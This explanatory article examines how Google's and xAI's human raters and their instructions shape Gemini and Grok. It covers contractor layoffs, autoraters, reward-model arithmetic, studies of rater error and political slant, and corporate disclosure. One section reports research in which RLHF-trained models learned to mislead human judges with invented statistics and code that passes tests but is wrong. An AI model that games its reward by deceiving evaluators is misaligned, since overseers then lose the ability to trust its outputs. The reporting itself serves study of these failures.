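To measure accuracy, a company needs correct answers to compare with the raters' answers. It can have a supervisor answer some tasks in advance and mix them in with the rest, or it can give the same task to several raters and treat the most common answer as correct. The second method actually measures agreement. The reports do not describe GlobalLogic's method. OpenAI's raters agreed on only about 73% of comparisons for InstructGPT, so 97% would be unrealistic for deciding which of two good answers is better. It is more reasonable for questions such as whether a picture shows a naked person.

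GlobalLogic banned the use of its social channels during working hours two weeks after union members had used them to circulate a survey on pay and conditions. There could still be a good reason to limit questions between raters, since people who settle on an answer together no longer give independent judgments. Whatever the reason, raters who can't ask a colleague about an unclear rule have to guess how the others will apply it.

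As a hypothetical example, Google has just told raters that Gemini may repeat a slur if the user supplied it. Three in ten raters apply the new rule, while the other seven haven't learned it and still mark every slur as a violation. A rater judges an answer in which Gemini quotes a slur from the user's message and explains it. GlobalLogic then compares the rating with that of another rater chosen at random.

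| How the rater decides | Chance of agreeing with the other rater | Work required |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the new rule | About 30% | Search the whole conversation to see who used the slur first |
| Marks every slur as a violation | About 70% | Spot the slur |

A rater who applies the new rule correctly will get a worse score and take longer than one who keeps marking every slur. Even a rater who thinks the new rule is an improvement is therefore safer marking every slur. If all the raters switched at once, they would always agree about this answer, but nobody gains by switching first. Any change to the guidelines can create the same problem.

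Answers that a supervisor had marked in advance under the new rule would help, because raters who still applied the old one would soon see their scores fall. But raters learn only from the cases the supervisor includes. If every slur in the marked tasks came from a user, raters might conclude that slurs are now acceptable and stop checking who introduced them, which would make their ratings more lenient than Google's rule.

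The published accounts show that GlobalLogic's raters worked under the two pressures that would make this likely, but none shows that it happened there.

### The 2025 layoffs

GlobalLogic laid off hundreds of workers in the first months of 2025. In August it laid off more than 200 others in at least two rounds. Andrew Lauzon, who had joined the company in March 2024, was told by email on August 15. He asked for a reason, "and they said ramp-down on the project — whatever that means", according to Goreja.

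Many workers believed GlobalLogic was punishing them for complaining about pay and job security. The company paid the super raters it hired directly $28 to $32 an hour, while those hired through subcontractors got $18 to $22 for the same work. The workers' suspicion was understandable, because the company had fired organizers earlier that year. Besides Ricardo Levario, it had fired Michael Bailey, a super rater who shared a recording of his own disciplinary meeting in a private chat for union members. But more than 200 people is a lot to dismiss over a union campaign, and the company would also have laid people off if it needed fewer raters.

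Google spokesperson Courtenay Mencini said that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors employed the workers and were responsible for their working conditions, and that Google audits its suppliers against a code of conduct. GlobalLogic declined to comment, according to HR Grapevine's *'Cut off'*. In January 2025 the National Labor Relations Board ruled that Google was a joint employer of a different group of contractors. That ruling might have strengthened the raters' case, but a court nullified it in April.

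In 2026, more than 4,500 Google employees signed a petition for protections such as guaranteed severance. TechSpot's *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections* mentions the contractors' earlier dismissal, but the demands it lists are for Google's own staff.

### From human raters to automatic ones

WIRED also reviewed internal documents suggesting that GlobalLogic was developing AI that could automate rating, and some workers feared they were training their own replacement. Other outlets' summaries disagree about whose system it was, with Goreja attributing it to Google and HR Grapevine to GlobalLogic. Neither summary quotes the documents or shows that the system had replaced anyone by August.

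The fear was common among data workers. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 36% believed they were training AI to do their own jobs, and 52% believed they were training it to do other people's jobs.

Google was already using automatic raters by February 2025, when its *AI responsibility update* said that "AI autoraters streamline evaluation and labeling processes". An autorater is a model that scores answers in place of a person. Developers can use one as a reward model, or use it to label data or compare finished versions of a chatbot.

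Engineers can build an autorater by training it on existing human ratings. It then learns what raters did, which may differ from what their guidance told them to do. In the invented case above, most ratings treat every slur as a violation, so the autorater would learn to do the same. Engineers would probably test it by how often it agreed with human raters, so copying their mistake would raise its score.

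Another way is to have a language model apply the written rules to each answer. This might work better than hurrying people. The model could read a long conversation in seconds to find who used the slur first, and fewer workers would have to look at disturbing material. But it would still have to interpret vague wording, and if engineers adjusted its judgments to match those of human raters, it could reproduce the raters' shortcuts.

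Both methods would let the guidance stay in use after the people who worked under it had left. When Google changed the rule on skipping, a rater objected, and the complaint eventually became public. An autorater would have applied the new rule with no rater there to object. An autorater trained on old ratings would also keep applying a rule that Google had withdrawn until engineers retrained it.

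Automatic rating also makes Google's account of its raters less reassuring. Google told the Guardian that ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms or models", which leaves open an indirect effect. Its December 2024 statement also denied only a direct effect, and mentioned only algorithms.

A rating that Google collected only to measure Gemini could still end up shaping it through an autorater. For example, a person might score an answer so that engineers can compare two versions of the chatbot. That score could later help train an autorater, whose scores could then help train the next Gemini.

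## What uninformed or slanted ratings do to a model

A reward model learns from raters' choices, so anything that changes those choices can change the chatbot. The damage depends on whether raters make different mistakes or the same one. Guessing by some raters shrinks the difference in score that the model learns between a good answer and a bad one, but if most raters make the same mistake, the model can learn to score the bad answer higher.

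### From raters' choices to rewards

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* describes reward models that rate answers with the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, a statistical method for turning the results of comparisons into scores. In the simple version for two answers, usually called the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

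Here rA and rB are the rewards, the scores that the reward model gives the two answers, and exp is the exponential function. The probability depends only on the gap between the rewards. It is 50% if they are equal, 73% if A's is higher by 1, and 88% if A's is higher by 2.

During training, developers already know what the raters chose and need to find the rewards, so they use the formula in reverse. If p is the share of raters who chose A, the gap that fits their choices is:

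rA − rB = ln(p / (1 − p))

where ln is the natural logarithm. A real reward model has to fit thousands of comparisons at once, often with only one or two ratings for each pair of answers, so it won't reproduce this gap exactly. The calculation still tells us which answer the ratings favor and how strongly.

A small gain in reward may change a chatbot's answers very little, because training also penalizes the chatbot for drifting from its starting point.

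### Guesses and shared mistakes

This example reuses the invented question about lisinopril and potassium supplements, and its numbers are also invented. Answer A is cautious and correct, while answer B is reassuring and fluent but wrong.

Suppose medical experts choose A, the correct answer, 90% of the time. The reward gap is then 2.20. If only 20% of the raters are experts and the other 80% are laypeople who guess, choosing A half the time, A's share falls to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58, which gives a gap of 0.32. A still gets the higher reward, but its advantage is only about a seventh as large.

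Laypeople might do worse than chance, because B is the more appealing answer. If they choose A only 35% of the time, A's share falls to 0.46 and the gap becomes −0.16. The reward model then scores the wrong answer higher, even though the experts nearly always rejected it.

| Who rates the answers | Share choosing A | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Experts only | 90% | 2.20 |
| 20% experts, 80% laypeople who guess | 58% | 0.32 |
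| 20% experts, 80% laypeople who choose A 35% of the time | 46% | −0.16 |
| The same people, with each layperson counting one tenth as much as an expert | 74% | 1.06 |
| The same people, but only half the laypeople count one tenth | 52% | 0.09 |

When laypeople guess, they choose A, the correct answer, half the time. This shrinks A's lead, but even a few experts are enough to keep A ahead. With this mix of raters, B wins only if laypeople choose A less than 40% of the time.

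Collecting more ratings helps when laypeople guess, because developers can then measure a small gap reliably. If laypeople share a mistake, though, more ratings from the same kinds of people would only strengthen the reward model's preference for B.

Giving laypeople less weight helps. If each one counts a tenth as much as an expert, A's share rises to 0.74 and the gap to 1.06. Google could use the notes from Gemini's raters to do something like this, but only for laypeople who realize they need to write one. If only half of them do, the gap is just 0.09.

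Researchers are also working on training methods that account for differences in annotators' expertise. *REALM* (2026) tests one on simulated annotators, including a group in which two who are right 10% of the time outnumber one who is right 90% of the time. Some of the simulated errors are systematic, meaning they are predictable if you know which annotator made them.

That kind of correction needs raters who differ from one another. xAI told its tutors to look for "woke ideology". If they all follow that instruction, it affects the ratings from every group of tutors, and weighting those ratings differently can't remove its effect.

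For example, suppose tutors asked whether Disney's diversity quota is unfair would normally split evenly between a plain yes and a qualified yes, but the rule leads 80% of them to choose the plain yes. The reward gap rises from 0 to 1.39, and hiring more tutors under the same rule would not change it.

Checking how often tutors agree would not reveal the problem either. Two tutors chosen at random would agree 50% of the time without the rule and 68% of the time with it, so the slanted ratings would look more reliable.

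### Confident but wrong answers

Well before the instructions for Grok and Gemini leaked, researchers had evidence that raters make the same mistakes as one another. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo asked crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, to judge 900 texts, mostly written by chatbots. One group looked for ten kinds of error, and another scored overall quality from 1 to 5. A factual error lowered the overall score much less than a refusal to answer a reasonable request.

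In a second experiment, the researchers secretly instructed chatbots to sound either cautious or authoritative. Crowdworkers looked for factual errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves.

| Instruction to the chatbot | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
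| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three kinds of answer by accuracy in exactly the wrong order. They found the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, which had the most, even though they were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers were judging their own experiment and acknowledged that their ratings were not strictly unbiased, but the difference between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for a few disputed cases to explain.

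Hosking and colleagues also mixed in answers that the chatbots had written for a different question. These answers were irrelevant, but their facts were no less accurate. Crowdworkers still marked them down for factual errors, probably because they had already decided the answers were bad.

A rater's impression of an answer's style can affect the score they give it for accuracy, and presumably the reverse. This is a problem for Google's defense that its raters score only the parts of an answer they understand, because a layperson who intends to judge only the style of a medical answer may still be influenced by how accurate it seems.

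In one experiment, crowdworkers who had just checked an answer for a list of errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely than the scores of people who had not seen the list. A tutor who has been looking for "woke ideology" might therefore let it count for more in the overall score, even if xAI never asked for that. The experiment used ordinary errors such as repetition, so it supports the general effect but did not test political judgments.

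Medical answers are the most worrying case for Gemini. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) reports that lay participants rated inaccurate AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as doctors' answers. The inaccurate answers scored slightly higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. People who can't tell the two apart would choose the doctor's answer about half the time, like the guessing laypeople in the invented example, so their ratings would weaken the reward for accuracy but not reverse it.

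Raters' mistakes can also get worse once a model trains on them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. People then judged whether the output was correct, without knowing whether it came from before or after the training. The 35 people who judged the answers, many of them teachers, writers or students, had three minutes for each. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs and had ten minutes for each.

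| What the model trained on | People accepted wrong output before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, with a reward model based on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passage questions, with a reward model based on judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, with a reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved of the trained models' output 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the models were barely more accurate. In one answer about academic publishing, the trained model invented statistics that convinced the person judging it. The models' programs became harder to read, and some incorrect ones still passed every test the students wrote.

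The judges used the full three minutes for the passage questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become careless. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the main cause was the flawed reward.

Rushed ratings can't fully explain why the false answers became more convincing either. One of the two reward models for the passage questions was trained on ratings from people with no time limit, and the effect still appeared. Google's raters reportedly had as little as 10 minutes for some tasks, which could only make such errors harder to catch.

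The experiment used models that are tiny by current standards, and it covered only two kinds of task. It also didn't compare more and less capable judges, so it doesn't show how much better specialists would have done.

### Experts and laypeople

More recent studies have compared experts with laypeople directly. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked trained writers and chatbots to imitate 50 famous authors in passages of up to 450 words. Then 28 people with graduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers compared the passages in pairs, without knowing which ones came from a chatbot.

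When the chatbots worked only from instructions and examples, trained readers and general readers had opposite preferences. The study's odds ratios imply that trained readers thought the chatbot's passage was better written about 27% of the time, and general readers about 57% of the time.

The general readers hardly agreed with one another about individual pairs. Their agreement was 0.08, against 0.41 for the trained readers, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But as a group the general readers favored the chatbot, and a reward model would learn that preference, so a developer would be wrong to dismiss their ratings as harmless noise.

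Under the Bradley–Terry formula, ratings from the trained readers alone would put the human passages ahead by a reward gap of about 1. In a pool of 20% trained readers and 80% general readers, only 49% of choices would go to the human passages, so the trained readers' clear preference would disappear.

Calling the general readers wrong would be unfair, because questions about good prose don't have correct answers the way questions about potassium do. Their preferences may even be the better guide for a chatbot that writes for the public.

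The difference between the groups also changed with the model's training. After the researchers trained ChatGPT on an author's complete works, both groups preferred its passages, the trained readers 58% of the time and the general readers 70%. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports that the gap between expert and lay judgments of writing quality fell from 38.7 to 6.7 percentage points after such training. A company that measured how far its raters differed from experts would have to repeat the measurement as its models changed.

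Expertise also matters less for some uses of ratings than for others. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examines MultiPref, a collection of preference comparisons by both crowdworkers and experts. Two experts who judged the same pair of answers disagreed 50.1% of the time, but the experts' choices and the crowdworkers' choices ranked the models in the same order. A perfect match is easier to get when there are only a few models to rank, but the result is plausible because disagreements about individual answers can cancel out over a large test.

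This gives some support to Google's claim that the ratings are useful in aggregate. If Google used them only to learn which version of Gemini was better overall, raters without specialist knowledge may have done little harm. A reward model is more vulnerable because it learns from each choice between two answers.

Replacing raters with AI models might not remove lay preferences. The three AI judges in *Whose Gold?* agreed with the crowdworkers' majority more often than with the experts' majority, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. AI judges may do better on other tasks. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two AI judges' ratings of emotional support came fairly close to the average ratings of clinically trained experts, with agreement between 0.63 and 0.72. The experts' agreement with each other ranged from 0.80 on whether a reply was soothing to 0.40 on the hardest quality to judge.

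Experts make mistakes too, especially when they check difficult claims. In *DeepFact* (2026), PhD-level specialists checked AI-written reports in fields where they had published peer-reviewed work. They had chosen the research questions and knew their full pay depended on passing hidden tests, but they judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly.

If experts chose the correct answer that rarely in a comparison, the reward gap would be 0.44, far below the 2.20 in the invented example. The invented example probably fits the case of potassium and lisinopril better, since a doctor or pharmacist can quickly look up a well-known drug interaction. For questions at the edge of a field, hiring experts may improve the ratings less than a company would hope.

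### Political slant

Politics is harder to study because researchers often can't mark one answer as correct. They can still test whether ratings from people with different politics produce different models.

A reward model can also develop a political slant that nobody intended. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) reports that three openly available reward models trained on human preferences all favored left-leaning statements. The researchers then trained their own reward models on data about truthfulness and checked that data for political content that might explain a slant. These models gave higher rewards to left-leaning statements than to right-leaning ones in 11 of 12 cases.

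This gives some support to Musk's complaint that chatbots lean left even when nobody intends it. It doesn't show whether the slant is an error, because the left-leaning statements may have been more accurate on average or may only have resembled the true statements in wording or subject. Either way, xAI could not have assumed that leaving politics out of the tutors' instructions would make the ratings neutral.

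In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. Conservatives rated the answers as about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did.

The researchers then trained separate copies of seven models, some on liberals' ratings and others on an equal number of conservatives' ratings. The copies trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. The effect is small, but the ratings came from real people who had no instructions to favor either side. An AI model scored the results, and its scores matched human experts' judgments 85% of the time.

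Training on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness made no significant difference to how toxic the models' answers were, so a slant in one kind of rating does not necessarily affect everything a chatbot does.

Ali and colleagues also tested ways to handle disagreement among raters. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings reduced toxic answers by about 53% more than training on the majority's ratings. Averaging the ratings worked almost as well as keeping them all, and using only answers on which everyone agreed worked worst. A majority vote would be especially harmful in the potassium example because, with enough raters, it would discard the 46% of choices that went to the correct answer.

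*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger political differences. The researchers trained pairs of identical models on preferences from simulated users based on answers to Pew Research Center surveys. One copy in each pair learned from an audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other from the reverse. The researchers then asked both copies 160 survey questions that had not appeared in training and on which the parties differ sharply.

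The copies of Qwen, a small model, chose different answers to 41% of the questions, compared with 21% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS and 12% for Mistral. Chance variation in training could explain some of those differences. But in all five runs for each model, the copy trained mostly on Democrats' preferences gave the more Democratic answers on average.

The slant could also spread to subjects the simulated users had not rated. The researchers removed one broad area at a time, such as economic policy, from the training questions and tested the models on it. Qwen's copies still differed on roughly 34% to 40% of the questions, depending on the prompt's wording. The effect was weaker and less consistent in the other two models. If Grok behaved like Qwen, tutors' ratings of answers about diversity programs could also have affected its answers about taxes.

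In a further test on an even smaller model, Törnberg and colleagues increased the number of simulated users who rated each training question from 10 to 50. The share of test questions on which the two copies differed rose from 21% to 33%. The extra users were no more partisan than the first ones, but their ratings kept pushing in the same direction.

When both copies learned from the pooled feedback of the whole survey population, they differed on only 4% of questions, compared with 32% when each learned from a separate audience. The researchers ran each condition only once, so the exact figures are uncertain.

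xAI could not fix a slanted scoring rule in quite the same way. Hiring tutors with more varied politics would balance their personal opinions, but all of them would still be looking for "woke ideology". It would need ratings from people who had not received the rule, or a matching rule about right-wing ideology.

These experiments changed who gave the ratings, not the written instructions, so they are an imperfect guide to the effects of the tutor rules. They also used multiple-choice questions and a deliberately extreme split between the parties. A rule that every tutor follows could produce ratings even more uniform than a 90% majority would, but the reported rule covered a set of faults narrower than the range of things Democrats and Republicans disagree about.

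### What Google and xAI have not disclosed

Google and xAI train Gemini and Grok partly on human preferences, but neither company appears to have disclosed which of the ratings described in the news reports it used for training, or how it weighted them. Törnberg and colleagues note that AI providers in general disclose little about how they use feedback in later versions of their models.

For Gemini, the missing details could determine which answer wins. In the potassium example, where experts choose the correct answer 90% of the time and laypeople 35%, the correct answer wins as long as laypeople's ratings carry less than about 73% of the total weight. With a team made up mostly of laypeople, Google could stay below that limit by giving specialists' ratings enough weight, or exceed it by weighting every rating equally.

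Outsiders don't know how many of the Grok tutors' ratings concerned politics or how heavily xAI trained the model on them. The intensity of training can make a large difference. When Törnberg's team trained the two copies of Qwen less intensively on the same kind of partisan feedback, the copies differed on 3% of the test questions instead of 41%.

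## What the reports show that public documents did not

By December 2024, when TechCrunch reported on the rules for Gemini's raters, Google had published a list of things Gemini should avoid and sample questions with the kind of answers it wanted. xAI had published much less about how Grok should answer, so the leaked tutor rules added more to what outsiders knew.

### What Google had published

Google released its policy guidelines for the Gemini app and a statement of its approach on July 25, 2024, according to Axios' *Google lays out behavior code for Gemini chatbot* (2024). Both were public when the no-skip rule and the comparisons with Claude were reported. The 2023 guidance for Bard's raters predates both documents, and so does the looser rule on hate speech, if AllMind's date of April 2024 is right. AllMind called that rule a departure from Google's safety commitments, but by its own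 dating, Google had not yet released these guidelines.

In the guidelines, Google lists six kinds of output that Gemini should avoid: threats to child safety, dangerous activities, gore, harmful factual errors, harassment and discrimination, and sexually explicit material. It adds that context matters, for instance when a request has an educational or artistic purpose. The wording barely changed between September 2024 and August 2026.

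Google's *Our approach to the Gemini app* is more useful for predicting answers. If a user asks whether North Dakota or South Dakota is better, Gemini should explain that people disagree and give a range of information. If a user wants arguments that the moon landing was fake, Gemini should explain that the claim is false and mention some popular arguments for it. If a user asks for a letter in favor of lower taxes, Gemini should simply write one.

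Those examples come from the August 2026 version. In 2024, Axios described another example, missing from that version, in which Gemini should decline to say whom to vote for in the next US presidential election and refer the user to Google's search engine. Google may have changed its policy or just removed an example about an election that was over. Much of the remaining text is probably original, because it still includes a promise that Gems, customized versions of Gemini, will "soon" give users more control. Google was already describing Gems as coming soon in July 2024.

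Gemini's behavior somewhat supports the statement. In the Washington Post's June 2026 test, Gemini presented both sides in 93% of its answers to political questions, roughly what a reader of Google's examples would expect.

Google had also explained publicly what raters' work was for. *An overview of the Gemini app*, by Google executives Manyika and Hsiao, describes the same use of a reward model as Google's research papers. Manyika and Hsiao write that evaluators assess answers and suggest improvements, and that this feedback "becomes part of the Gemini learning process". They last updated the document on July 25, 2024, less than five months before Google denied to TechCrunch that ratings had a direct effect on its algorithms. In its statement of approach, Google also says it depends on "a global network of raters to help train and test Gemini".

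Neither document mentions GlobalLogic, but the company's own website showed that raters do more than measure Gemini, although Google's reply could be read to mean that measuring is all they do.

Manyika and Hsiao also mention guidelines on how Gemini should represent itself, including whether it should seem to have feelings, but they don't print them. So Google was open about having further rules for Gemini's behavior. According to Google, a web version of the overview from August 2026 still has a section on human feedback.

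### What xAI had published

xAI's best-known statement about Grok was a slogan. Its documentation for developers called Grok "a maximally truth-seeking AI that provides insightful, unfiltered truths about the universe", as Stanford CRFM recorded in 2025. The slogan has lasted. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on June 30, says the company's mission is to understand the universe through "maximally truth-seeking and helpful AI".

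xAI's other public documents mostly deal with risks and with what users may do. The card for Grok 4.20 organizes its safety assessment around malicious use and loss of control. The later card for Grok 4.6 refers users to xAI's acceptable use policy and advises against letting the model make high-stakes decisions in medicine, law or finance without expert checks. An acceptable use policy can prohibit using Grok to harass people, but it doesn't cover how Grok should answer a question about diversity quotas.

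In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, compared what developers had published about how their models were meant to behave. Its *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) lists "No detailed specification available" for both Gemini and Grok. OpenAI's Model Spec, by contrast, ranks the instructions a model may receive and has a public history of changes.

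The entry is fair to xAI but a little harsh on Google. Someone who has read Google's examples can make a good guess that Gemini should answer "Is it unfair for Disney to use a diversity quota?" with a range of views, since the question has no clear answer. They would learn almost nothing from xAI's slogan, because a tutor who prefers a plain yes and one who prefers a qualified yes can each believe their choice is the truthful one.

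### The reported instructions beside the public texts

Some of the reported rules concern the chatbot's behavior, such as what a good answer contains, while others concern the rating process, such as which tasks a rater must accept. The distinction matters when inferring a company's intent, because a company can change how people rate answers without wanting different answers. Google's no-skip rule, for example, required laypeople to score answers about cardiology but contained no instructions about what Gemini should tell heart patients.

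| Reported instruction or task | Kind of rule | Nearest public statement | Did the public text include it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI: look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture" | Behavior | Grok is "maximally truth-seeking" | No mention |
| xAI: don't claim that both sides have merit when they do not | Behavior | The same slogan | Implied |
| xAI: agree to work with sexual and violent material | Process | Grok may produce "sexual situations, or violence" | No mention of the work |
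| xAI: train Grok to take part in sexual exchanges | Behavior | The same warning | Stated as a possible output, not as an aim |
| Google: don't skip unfamiliar subjects | Process | Experts write or review the example answers used to train Gemini | No mention |
| Google: let Gemini repeat a user's hate speech | Behavior | Gemini should not generate dehumanizing statements, but context matters | Perhaps implied |
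| Google: compare Gemini's answers with Claude's | Process | Raters help "train and test Gemini" | Testing stated, rivals not mentioned |

None of these is a flat contradiction, though the "woke" rule comes closest. If xAI's staff flagged the Disney answer for its claim about quotas, which was mild and quite possibly correct, and not just for its wording, that would be hard to reconcile with "unfiltered truths".

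xAI's public warning about sexual material differs from the workers' accounts in who is responsible for it. In the company's FAQ, which Stanford CRFM quotes, Grok may produce such dialogue if users "choose certain features or choose to input suggestive or coarse language". A parent reading this would think of sexual answers as something a teenager might provoke. The manager who spoke to the Washington Post described a team that was training Grok to take part. Both can be true, but the FAQ leaves out the company's share of the work.

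Google's public rules on sexual material were much clearer. Under the guidelines, Gemini should not produce pornography or other explicit depictions of sex. These rules supported a rater's objection to an answer involving nudity and bondage, so Google's position was clear without leaked documents.

The public text could easily mislead readers about the raters' expertise. Manyika and Hsiao write that the example answers used in training are "typically either written by experts or generated by a model and reviewed by experts", but that preference ratings teach the reward model what "people" prefer. Most readers would probably miss the change of word and think that experts had judged Gemini's medical answers.

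The no-skip rule still affects how well Google can keep a public promise. Google's guidelines say Gemini should not give medical information that conflicts with established medical consensus, but a rater without medical knowledge may miss such a conflict. *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* separately advises users not to rely on Gemini for medical advice, without telling them who checked the answers.

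The published guidelines also help explain why Google told Bard's raters in 2023 that a wrong release date for a Michael Jackson film was a minor mistake. They rule out only errors that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances, so by July 2024 the public could have inferred that Google tolerated smaller errors.

The public text most relevant to repeated slurs is an example in which Gemini should summarize a user's uploaded article "without inserting new information or value judgments". If a historian uploaded a racist pamphlet from the 1920s, a faithful summary would have to repeat its ideas and perhaps some of its language. Google's allowance for educational uses also suggests that Gemini could repeat this material. The example and the allowance fit the reported rule on repetition fairly well.

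It fits less well with misinformation, which AllMind says the same rule covered. In the moon landing example, Gemini has to correct the false claim as well as repeat the arguments for it. A rater who let Gemini repeat a user's false claim about vaccines without correcting it would depart from that example. The reported rule doesn't specify whether a correction was necessary.

The comparisons with Claude are the least surprising, since Google had said that raters tested Gemini. The public documents did not indicate that raters would see a rival's answers, but the comparisons show little about how Google wanted Gemini to behave.

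### From an instruction to an intention

Leaked guidance, like a company's public statements, is imperfect evidence of what the company wants. Its most serious weakness is that reporters choose what to quote.

A hypothetical calculation shows how much that choice can matter. Suppose a reader thinks xAI was equally likely to be aiming for the political center or to the right of it. Suppose also that 20% of the worked examples in its guidance would mark down a mild progressive answer if it was aiming for the center, and 60% would if it was aiming further right. A reporter reads some of the examples and quotes one that marks down such an answer, if there is one.

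| Examples the reporter read | Chance of finding one if xAI aimed for the center | Chance if it aimed further right | Reader's new estimate that xAI aimed further right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 60% | 75% |
| 5 | 67% | 99% | 60% |
| 20 | 99% | Nearly 100% | 50% |

A quoted example is fairly good evidence of a company's slant if the reporter read only that one, but almost no evidence if the reporter could pick from 20, because even a company aiming for the center would have supplied something to quote. The quotation looks the same to the reader in both cases, and none of the accounts of the Disney answer gives the number of examples that Business Insider saw. This is less of a problem for the instruction to look for "woke ideology", which was a general rule, not one case picked from many.

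Guidance can also change quickly. xAI reportedly advised workers to skip sexual content, then reversed that advice within months. A leak of the rules from before the change would have given the public the opposite impression of the company's aims from a leak after it. An undated page of guidance is therefore weak evidence about a particular model, even if genuine.

Gemini's contractor may have added some rules itself, such as the short deadlines, but Google defended the no-skip rule as its own.

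Workers may also misunderstand the purpose of a task. Manyika and Hsiao point out that preference data sometimes includes offensive or incorrect text so that a model can learn to avoid it. A rater who spends a week reading abusive answers might conclude that the company wants more of them, even though the rater's low scores are meant to prevent such answers.

Even when a company wrote a rule and meant it, the result may not be what it intended. OpenAI's instruction to reward humility made some hedging predictable, but the company did not want a chatbot that couldn't commit to an answer about a cannonball and a pumpkin.

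Still, a scored example is usually better evidence than a slogan. xAI would describe Grok as truth-seeking whether it was aiming for the center or for the right, so in the invented calculation the slogan would leave the reader's estimate at 50% no matter how often the company repeated it. To score an example, the company has to choose between answers. It also pays people to follow the example and may train a model on the results. If xAI's managers had disagreed with the decision on the Disney answer, leaving the example in the tutors' training material would have made their data worse.

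Public examples can be just as specific, as Google's are, but outsiders can't tell whether raters received the same ones. Google could have taught its raters the moon landing example word for word, or its communications staff could have written it for the website after the raters had finished. The strongest evidence of a company's intention would combine a public example, matching guidance for raters and a chatbot that behaves accordingly. For Gemini's political answers, the public has the example and the chatbot's behavior, but not the guidance for raters.

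### What the transparency index found

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. IBM came first with 95, and xAI tied for last with the image company Midjourney at 14. Google was in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36, and its score had fallen by 6 points since 2024.

The average fell from 58 to about 41 in the same period, but the researchers had rewritten many of the indicators, so the two years' scores are not strictly comparable. xAI was new to the index and did not prepare a report about itself, so the researchers collected the information. Google supplied its own answers. Companies that did so tended to score higher, and part of the gap between the two firms may reflect this difference.

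Four of the indicators are directly relevant to the leaked instructions. Their scores come from Stanford CRFM's xAI report and *Google Transparency Report*.

| Has the company disclosed... | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| its instructions to the people who produce training data? | No | No |
| which behaviors it permits, restricts or prohibits? | Yes | No |
| how it wants the model to respond? | Yes | Yes |
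| a system prompt? | No | Yes |

xAI earned its point for desired responses with the sentence about "unfiltered truths". That is a low bar, and it shows that the index mostly counts whether a company has published something and not how much a reader can learn from it. On prohibited behaviors, Stanford CRFM gave xAI nothing because it was unclear from the company's documents whether Grok had any.

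Neither company disclosed its instructions. Google's answer about them, as recorded by Stanford CRFM, cites guidelines it developed with the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies. One guideline is to "provide verified instructions and/or training materials for workers to follow". This confirms that Google believes raters should have instructions, but the answer doesn't include any.

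Google said it withheld details about its human-made data because attackers could use them to reconstruct or manipulate the training set. That concern is reasonable for a list of data suppliers. It might also apply to a detailed rule on slurs, which people could use to word abuse so that it passes. But an attacker would gain very little from learning that raters may not skip questions about cardiology. OpenAI had already published much of its InstructGPT guidance in 2022.

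### Whether the law requires disclosure

President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) on July 23, 2025, about five months after the tutor rules leaked. The order covers only language models that the federal government buys. It forbids developers to intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or they are "readily accessible to the end user".

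Under a strict reading, this could apply to the tutor rules. If xAI's instruction about "woke ideology" built a political judgment into Grok, users had no ready access to that judgment, so xAI would have to disclose it or remove it from any model it sold to the government.

In practice, the order makes that outcome unlikely. A vendor can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing the model's "system prompt, specifications, evaluations, or other relevant documentation", so it can publish a system prompt and keep its rater guidance private. Lawfare's *Evaluating the “Woke AI” Executive Order* calls this a low bar and notes that xAI and Anthropic were already posting their prompts. The order also names diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma, so officials applying it would have little reason to object to a rule against "woke" answers.

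The White House Office of Management and Budget had to turn the order into instructions for federal agencies, which it issued on December 11 in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, resources for users, and a way to report biased answers. xAI already publishes the first two kinds of document, but none of those discussed above contains the tutor rules.

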